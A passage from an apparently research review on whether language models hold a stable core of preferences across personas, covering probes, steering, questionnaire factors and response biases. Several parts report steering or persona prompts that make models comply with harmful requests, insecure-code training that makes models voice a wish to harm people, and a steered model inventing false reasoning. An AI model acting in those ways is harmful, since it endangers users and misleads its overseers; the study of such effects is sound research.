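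These probes might have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the training data for a new factuality probe. They tested it in two conversations, one where the model comes to claim consciousness and one where it comes to describe itself as a god. The probe's scores for answers about basic science and other general facts stayed roughly the same, but its scores for answers about the topic of the conversation reversed. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, but a science-fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker one.

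The split between general and role-related questions concerns factuality, but preferences may split in a similar way. A persona may change how the model evaluates options that matter to its role without changing how it evaluates others. An analyst looking for a stable core should therefore report probe scores for the two groups separately.

The direction may also change with the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness differ when researchers extract them under different personas. Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes on different personas, and these pointed in very different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. They caution that probes with different weights can pick up the same information, because activations are highly redundant.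 The probes' successful transfer between personas supports this, but the low similarity makes it harder to say that there is a single direction.

### Steering the choices

To test for causal effects, Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99. The intervention worked under every persona they tested, both for pairs of harmless tasks and for pairs with harmful ones. They chose the strongest setting after seeing results on the same 150 pairs, but that can hardly explain an effect this large.

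The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was undecided. It used a probe from layer 31 of 62. The later experiments found that steering works best at layer 23 and that layers 17 to 26 matter most, so the choice of layer probably explains much of the difference.

Steering barely worked in Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted its utilities more accurately than Gemma's. The probability of choosing a task moved by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and a much stronger intervention made little difference. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a direction can contain information about a variable without controlling the choices that depend on it.

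Even Gemma can choose without this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, at most 2% of the model's usual choices changed. Removing random directions changed 4% to 25%, which is odd because a random direction should overlap very little with anything the model uses. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions. They don't claim that theirs is unique, and a second direction predicted personas' utilities almost as well.

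Gilg and colleagues argue that the direction does more than track how closely the model follows its persona prompt. Steering can make the evil persona choose a harmless task, against its instructions. If the direction increased compliance, positive steering would favour the harmful task, whichever task's tokens they changed. Steering also worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message, and the trained Llama characters had no persona prompt to follow. This is good evidence against the simple compliance explanation but, as they acknowledge, it leaves open explanations based on instruction following in general or on how salient a task is. For example, adding the direction to a task's tokens might just mark it as the task to do.

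Their open-ended experiments help here because they involve no choice between tasks. When the evil persona answered questions about itself, steering in the positive direction raised a judge's rating of its evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1. This is what one would expect if steering strengthened whatever the current persona values. But part of the increase could also come from the model no longer refusing to play the role. In the published example, Gemma refuses to play the evil persona when asked what makes a life meaningful, and steering removes that refusal.

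*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) used a direction from another source. Berg and Kaiser took the average activations for passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted the average for passages about states such as distress and dread. A model then described two "zones" with meaningless names. They replayed this text to the model unchanged, steering only while it processed the passages about one zone, then turned steering off and asked it to choose a zone. In five of seven open models, positive steering made that zone more attractive and negative steering made it less so.

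The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and the model's predictions of a third person's choice shifted just as much. The value therefore seems to attach to the zone, so it could affect anyone's choice. This is closer to a stored evaluation than anything in the persona experiments, but the researchers created it by steering the model within a single conversation. To count as evidence for a core, the value would have to arise without steering and have the same effect on a villain's choice as on the Assistant's. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, although Gilg and colleagues could steer it almost completely with their own direction.

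### Preference, agreement or confidence

A direction that predicts choices may represent something broader than preference. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements, such as one on whether abortion should be legal, and asked whether it supported or opposed each. At layer 28 of 48, the first principal component of the activations accounted for 26.3% of their variance and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decisions. No other component had a correlation above 0.3 with the decisions.

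This component had little to do with values in particular. Lu and colleagues compared it with a direction that separates true from false statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". The statements' scores on the two directions correlated at 0.995. A correlation this high is easier to get when the statements form two well-separated groups, but it still indicates that the directions for "good" and "true" are nearly the same. Steering along the component also changed how the model classified news headlines and how it chose between a positive and a negative word. It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

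The direction is called the Valence-Assent Axis because it combines liking with agreement. Steering along it against the correct answer could make the model invent an argument for the wrong one. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by stating that "i" comes before "h". Because steering can change a model's written reasons along with its answer, those reasons are not independent evidence that a direction represents the model's values.

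The 26.3% describes how activations vary between statements in one context. Much of that variation may be unrelated to choice, so the figure doesn't measure the size of a preference core.

The direction may also reflect confidence. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that steering along its axis makes a model express more confidence and makes it less likely to revise its reasoning. When the researchers trained 50 models to prefer a particular word, the share of trials in which that word activated the axis most strongly rose from 21% to 36.2%. They interpret this as greater confidence after choosing the preferred word. A model may be more confident about options it prefers, so a probe for one could easily pick up the other.

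Refusal also overlaps with preference. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma in the positive direction, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%, and negative steering made it refuse some harmless ones. Strong positive steering sometimes made the model turn down tasks as beneath it, so the direction isn't simply the opposite of refusal. But if many of the options are harmful requests, a probe could predict utilities well by detecting what the model would refuse.

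### The geometry of personality

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play fictional characters from the two ends of 385 scales, such as joyful to miserable. For each scale, they took the difference between the average activations at the two ends as a direction. They then compared the correlations between every pair of directions with the correlations between the same scales in people's ratings of 2,000 characters.

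The match between the two tables of correlations was 0.765, and it fell only to 0.708 after the researchers removed pairs of scales that people treat as near-synonyms. Two principal components, intellectual competence and warmth, accounted for 59% of the variance in the model's directions. These are also the two main dimensions in studies of how people judge others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps 240 traits in a similar way to locate the default persona among other characters.

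The result is about the model's knowledge of personality, and a model can represent kindness and cruelty as opposites without preferring either. The method also can't reveal a core, because subtracting one end of a scale from the other removes whatever the two sets of characters share. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses this structure when it acts.

When they applied the directions to lines spoken by 256 other characters, the resulting profiles correlated with human ratings at a median of 0.33 over all the scales. The profiles that failed were often those of characters whose speech hides who they are. For example, Robin Hood's companion Little John, who speaks bluntly, came out as cold. A probe can thus accurately capture how a character speaks but miss the character's disposition, which would be a serious problem when looking for preferences underneath a persona.

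### Requirements for a match

If the factor matches a direction inside the model, the match should hold for new options and contexts. To test this, the analyst would estimate core values $\hat g_i$ from choices in several contexts and train a probe to predict them from activations in those same contexts. The analyst would then check whether the probe can predict the core values of new options from activations in a new context alone. The new options' core values would be estimated from choices in the training contexts.

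The probe should predict better than the Assistant's utilities do, as in any held-out test of a core. It should also score each option similarly in every context, apart from scale. If its scores track the new persona's utilities instead, the probe has found a shared direction.

A causal intervention could distinguish the two hypotheses. For each task, the researcher would replace the evil persona's position along the direction with the Assistant's position for the same task and leave the other activations unchanged. If the model stores the same evaluations in both contexts, the two positions are already equal and the choices won't change. If the direction expresses the current persona's evaluations and the model uses them, the evil persona should start to choose more like the Assistant. The researcher must first confirm that the direction influences choices, because in a model like Qwen-3.5-122B,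 where steering has little effect, choices could stay the same under either hypothesis.

Another experiment would remove only the shared part. Suppose two contexts each load 0.8 on the core, so that their utilities correlate at 0.64. If a set of directions contains only the core, removing it should bring that correlation close to zero while preserving each context's own preferences. Removing random directions should not do this. The set will probably need more than one direction, given how little changed when Gilg and colleagues removed their one direction.

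The options also need to rule out other explanations. Testing the probe on topics left out of its training, and comparing tasks within a topic, would show whether it detects more than subject matter. To control for truth, the researcher could include equally appealing true and false statements, which a preference probe shouldn't separate. To control for refusal, every option should be something the model is willing to do in every context. This is hard with an evil persona, because the harmful requests that most clearly distinguish it from the Assistant are the ones the Assistant refuses.

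## Does the dominant factor reflect values or a default way of answering?

A factor can be large and stable without reflecting values. Suppose a model strongly agrees, in every context, that it tries to be honest. At least five things could explain this:

- The model values honesty, so it tends to choose honest options even when nobody mentions honesty.
- It agrees with almost any statement, a response style called acquiescence.
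- It gives whichever answer people approve of, a response style called social desirability.
- Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, taught the default Assistant to describe itself this way.
- Nearly all human writing about honesty approves of it, so agreement is the likeliest continuation of the text.

The explanations make different predictions. In the table, "either" means that an explanation is compatible with both outcomes.

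| Explanation | Statement worded the opposite way | Options that people approve of equally | Model without post-training | Persona opposed to the Assistant | Choice with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Answer reverses | Preferences remain | Either | Either | Preferences remain, up to some price |
| Acquiescence | Answer stays the same | No preference, except for a position | Either | Habit remains | No preference |
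| Social desirability | Answer reverses | Preferences disappear | Either | Either | Preferences weaken |
| The Assistant's manner | Answer reverses | Either | Preferences absent | Preferences disappear | Either |
| Agreement in human text | Answer reverses | Preferences mostly disappear | Preferences present | Preferences change to suit the character | Either |

No single test separates all five. Opposite wording, for example, identifies only acquiescence.

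### One component across 45 questionnaires

The first component that Plisiecki and colleagues found spans an unusually wide range of topics. Their 45 questionnaires cover personality, emotion regulation, thinking style, values, relationships and well-being. Each of the 50 models answered one item per request, and the main prompt didn't specify who was answering. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. In random data of the same shape, the first would account for only about 8%, so chance can't explain its size.

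The dominant factor captures differences between models, so it would not reflect a value that all 50 models held to the same degree. The main result also comes from one neutral prompt, which is only one context among others, as Trhlik and colleagues' comparison with writing tasks showed.

To get the 47.1% figure, the researchers first ran a factor or component analysis within each questionnaire and used the first dimension to give every model one score per questionnaire. They then ran a component analysis on the 45 standardised scores. The figure is therefore a share of the variance in those 45 scores, not in the 1,354 items behind them.

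Summing items makes a shared influence look larger, because variation specific to single items partly cancels. Suppose a questionnaire has 30 items. Each gets 20% of its variance from a factor common to all questionnaires, 20% from a factor specific to this one, and 60% from the item alone. In the sum of the items, the common factor's share is

$$\frac{30^2 \times 0.2}{30^2 \times 0.2 + 30^2 \times 0.2 + 30 \times 0.6} \approx 0.48$$

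In the actual data, the first dimension accounted on average for about a third of the variance in a questionnaire's items, so the shared component probably accounts for much less than 47% of the variance in the answers themselves. Some summaries are also unreliable. For example, only two models gave usable answers to the coping questionnaire, so the researchers entered zeros for the other 48.

### Claims of experience and approved answers

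To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis rate 300 items on six properties. For 289 of these items, they could compare the ratings with the item's correlation with the component. Correlations were more positive for items about inner life, such as feelings and sensations (β = 0.23), and more negative for items that are socially desirable to agree with (β = −0.41). Both figures are standardised regression coefficients with the other properties held constant, and neither confidence interval includes zero. The other four properties, including how pleasant an item's content is, had no clear effect.

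Models at one end of the component therefore tend to claim feelings and bodily experiences, while models at the other end tend to give approved answers. But the six properties together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlate with the component. This figure describes differences between items, not between models.

A second prompt asked the models to answer as a typical human would. If models differ because some claim human experiences and others don't, this prompt should reduce their disagreement on items about experience. Plisiecki and colleagues built a score from the items on which disagreement fell, giving more weight to items where it fell more. The score correlated with the component at 0.864. This correlation is weaker support for the explanation than its size suggests, because the score averages ratings with positive weights, so a model that rates everything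 high would also get a high score.

The component could measure how thoroughly each model has learned the Assistant's manner. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest, as a first hypothesis, that companies train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But they point out that scores differ between models from the same company, which fits this hypothesis poorly. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, about two and a half standard deviations apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were even further apart.

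### Agreement regardless of content

None of the six properties measures acquiescence, which could also contribute to the component. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, estimates the effect of acquiescence on answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-worded. For neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

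Let $\bar R_f$ be a model's average rating of the forward items, $\bar R_r$ its average rating of the reversed ones, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The estimates of the trait and the response bias are

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar R_f - \bar R_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar R_f + \bar R_r}{2} - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both the forward and the reversed items has a neutral trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1. A model that averages 2 on the forward items and 4 on the reversed ones has a trait estimate of 2 and no bias.

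The correlation $\rho$ between $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ across respondents shows which of the two varies more. Differences in the trait push the averages in opposite directions, and differences in bias push them in the same direction. The share of the variance that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from 0.61 to 0.81 among 56 post-trained models. Bias therefore accounts for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% between models.

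Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out lowers the range only to about 78–87%. The correlations also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped the reversed items that contain a negation, so a failure to understand negation does not alone explain the result. Some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones, so "acquiescence" is a slightly misleading name for the bias.

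They then compared 29 scales and behavioural tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, the correlation between items averaged 0.61, and the usual reliability coefficients were high. On those balanced between regular and reversed items, the correlation fell to about zero. Once the bias cancels out, items meant to measure the same trait no longer rank the models similarly.

This is strong evidence against comparing models by their scores on one-sided questionnaires, but weaker evidence on whether a single model has stable values. If all the models had exactly the same level of a trait, the corrected correlation between items would also be zero. The sample also contains many small models, with a median size of 7.5 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had less bias, though still more than the average person.

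The correction also doesn't remove social desirability. A model that gives socially desirable answers will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", so its answers reverse when the wording does and count as a trait. The 10–19% of the variance that remains after correction therefore includes both socially desirable answering and any real differences in disposition.

Plisiecki and colleagues chose their item weights from the models' answers, without regard to which items were reversed. The first dimension of many questionnaires could therefore largely reflect a habit of giving high or low ratings. Acquiescence of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because it would make nearly all items correlate with the component in the same direction, and items about worry and loneliness have some of its strongest negative correlations. Separating values from rating habits would require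 repeating the analysis with equal numbers of forward and reversed items.

Acquiescence is less of a threat to utilities from pairwise choices, where presenting every pair in both orders cancels the corresponding bias.

### The Assistant at one end of persona space

If the dominant factor reflects the Assistant's manner, it helps to know how a model represents the Assistant differently from other characters. *The Assistant Axis* examines this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five prompts per role and asking the same 240 questions under each prompt. They averaged the activations for each role across its answers, then ran a principal component analysis on the averages.

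The first component ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as a bard, to professional ones, such as a reviewer. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two of the models. The default Assistant was close to the professional extreme but had intermediate positions on the next nine components.

The researchers defined the axis itself as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over the fully played roles. It pointed in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. They tested its effects by steering:

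- They prompted the models with 50 roles close to the Assistant, which the models normally combined with their identity as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to abandon that identity. Qwen, in the role of an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.
- Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this rate significantly, mostly because the models answered with something harmless instead of refusing.

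Subtracting an average over roles removes whatever the roles share, so the axis is not a preference core. The first component also depends on which roles are chosen, and a list with fewer roles such as ghost and bard might produce a different one.

A role's distance from the Assistant also doesn't measure how bad its values are. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models that had just played the demon answered harmful questions more often than models that had just played the angel. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value).

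In the São Paulo example, moving one model along the axis changes whether it claims a human life. This resembles Plisiecki and colleagues' finding that models differ in how much they claim inner experience. Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, so researchers could give these models the questionnaires while steering them. If steering shifted their answers along the 47.1% component, that would be evidence that the Assistant's manner explains the component.

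The study also suggests why writing tasks produce such similar utilities. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away when a user disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Trhlik and colleagues' contexts were all writing tasks or the bare question, so the ranking these contexts share may belong to the Assistant. One could test this by measuring the same utilities after a conversation that causes drift.

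### Can a trained character have values?

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model first learns to predict human text, which requires it to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The account comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't claim that the idea is original.

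Part of the evidence for the persona-selection account comes from unexpected effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code when users haven't asked for it can start to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect if the request explicitly asks for insecure code. The account's explanation is that sabotage is evidence of a malicious Assistant unless the user requested it, in which case it only shows that the Assistant follows instructions.

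Marks and colleagues argue that it makes sense to attribute beliefs, goals and values to a character in a story, even if not to the program that generates the story. They describe the Assistant's preferences as a major influence on what it does, and use these preferences to predict its behaviour in new situations. Their account therefore doesn't imply that the model's apparent values are only a part it plays.

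Philosophical work on what counts as a mind in a language model can help us judge whether to attribute desires to a model. Beckmann and Butlin describe interpretationism, the view that a system has desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They also discuss coherence as a criterion, since an entity whose desires conflict too much has no clear interests. Neither criterion rules out a desire just because training produced it. They note that Anthropic's training of Claude explicitly aims at a described character with a set of values.

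On this view, "values" and "the Assistant's manner" are compatible explanations, and a preference is a better candidate for a value the more kinds of choice it predicts. A preference against deception should affect advice, negotiation and reports about the model's own mistakes. Even if post-training created it, it is therefore a better candidate than a habit of opening answers with a polite phrase, which predicts little else.

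If the values belong to the Assistant, a villain persona's opposite choices aren't evidence that the Assistant lacks them, but they do show that those values aren't a preference core for the whole model.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model also has goals outside any character. The underlying program may have its own goals and use the Assistant as a mask, or it may be like a neutral simulator, with all goals belonging to the characters it simulates. If the mask view is right, a core of preferences could persist under every persona, whereas the simulator view predicts no such core, except where the characters happen to agree.

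### Before and after post-training

A base model, which hasn't had post-training, can help separate agreement in human text from the effects of later training. The strongest result comes from a test that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model has to continue a user message that describes a coin flip and stops just before the result. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant will do a task the model usually prefers, such as a probability problem. If it lands tails, the Assistant will do one the model usually avoids, such as planning to poison a water supply.

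In this example, Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, which combined five preferred tasks with five avoided ones and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

A base model is trained on plenty of text that condemns poisoning, but this didn't affect its predictions about the coin, so learning what people approve of isn't enough to produce the effect. The effect also appears in the user's message, where the model isn't writing as the Assistant, so a default way of answering can't fully explain it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or that the model itself may have acquired similar preferences. A narrower explanation is that safety training makes any text leading to a harmful task less likely. Repeating the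 test with pairs of harmless tasks would help rule that out.

Base models already contain some of the material from which post-training builds the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* took an axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions towards the Assistant. The base models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants or other helpful people, so the axis already had a related meaning in them.

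Other results suggest that post-training adds a lot. In Ajayi and colleagues' test with improved options, a GLM-4.5 model without chat training had by far the least consistent choices. This could mean it has less coherent preferences, or it is worse at answering in the required format. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so it is unknown whether the bias in ratings exists before post-training.

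### Tests still missing for a preference core

Researchers have run at least a partial version of each test in the table, but mostly on questionnaires or in a single context. Meyer and colleagues balanced the wording to compare models with one another. To test for a core, researchers would instead give one model a balanced questionnaire in many contexts and estimate its trait and bias in each. Trait estimates that agreed across contexts would be evidence of a core, but agreement between the bias estimates would indicate only a persistent habit of answering.

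Okada and colleagues matched pairs of statements for desirability, but no study described here has matched the outcomes used to estimate utilities. Many of these outcomes, such as curing a disease and starting a war, differ too much in desirability to be matched. Social desirability couldn't explain a model's choices if they stayed consistent within matched pairs in every context, but inconsistent choices would be ambiguous, because matching would hide a sincere preference for good outcomes along with a faked one.

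Gilg and colleagues' evil persona is the clearest test with an opposing character. Its utilities were almost unrelated to the Assistant's, which counts against a response style that dominates both personas' choices. The result doesn't help decide whether the Assistant's utilities reflect its values or its manner, because the evil persona could lack both. A more useful test would be a persona that opposes the Assistant's style but shares its values, such as a rude and sarcastic character who still cares about other people. If its utilities stayed close to the Assistant's, manner of speaking would be a poor explanation for them.

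Choices that require a sacrifice are the hardest to arrange, because it isn't clear what a language model would consider a loss. Giving up a hypothetical sum of money is a sacrifice only if the model already prefers having it. Giving up a correct answer is a better candidate, since training usually rewards correct answers. Slama and colleagues' reading task, in which correct answers earned money for a named entity, came close to testing this. But the models gave up nothing by answering correctly, so the task tested effort more than sacrifice. A stricter version would let the model help a preferred cause only by giving a worse answer, vary how much worse the answer had to be, and check whether the model stopped helping at a similar point in different contexts.
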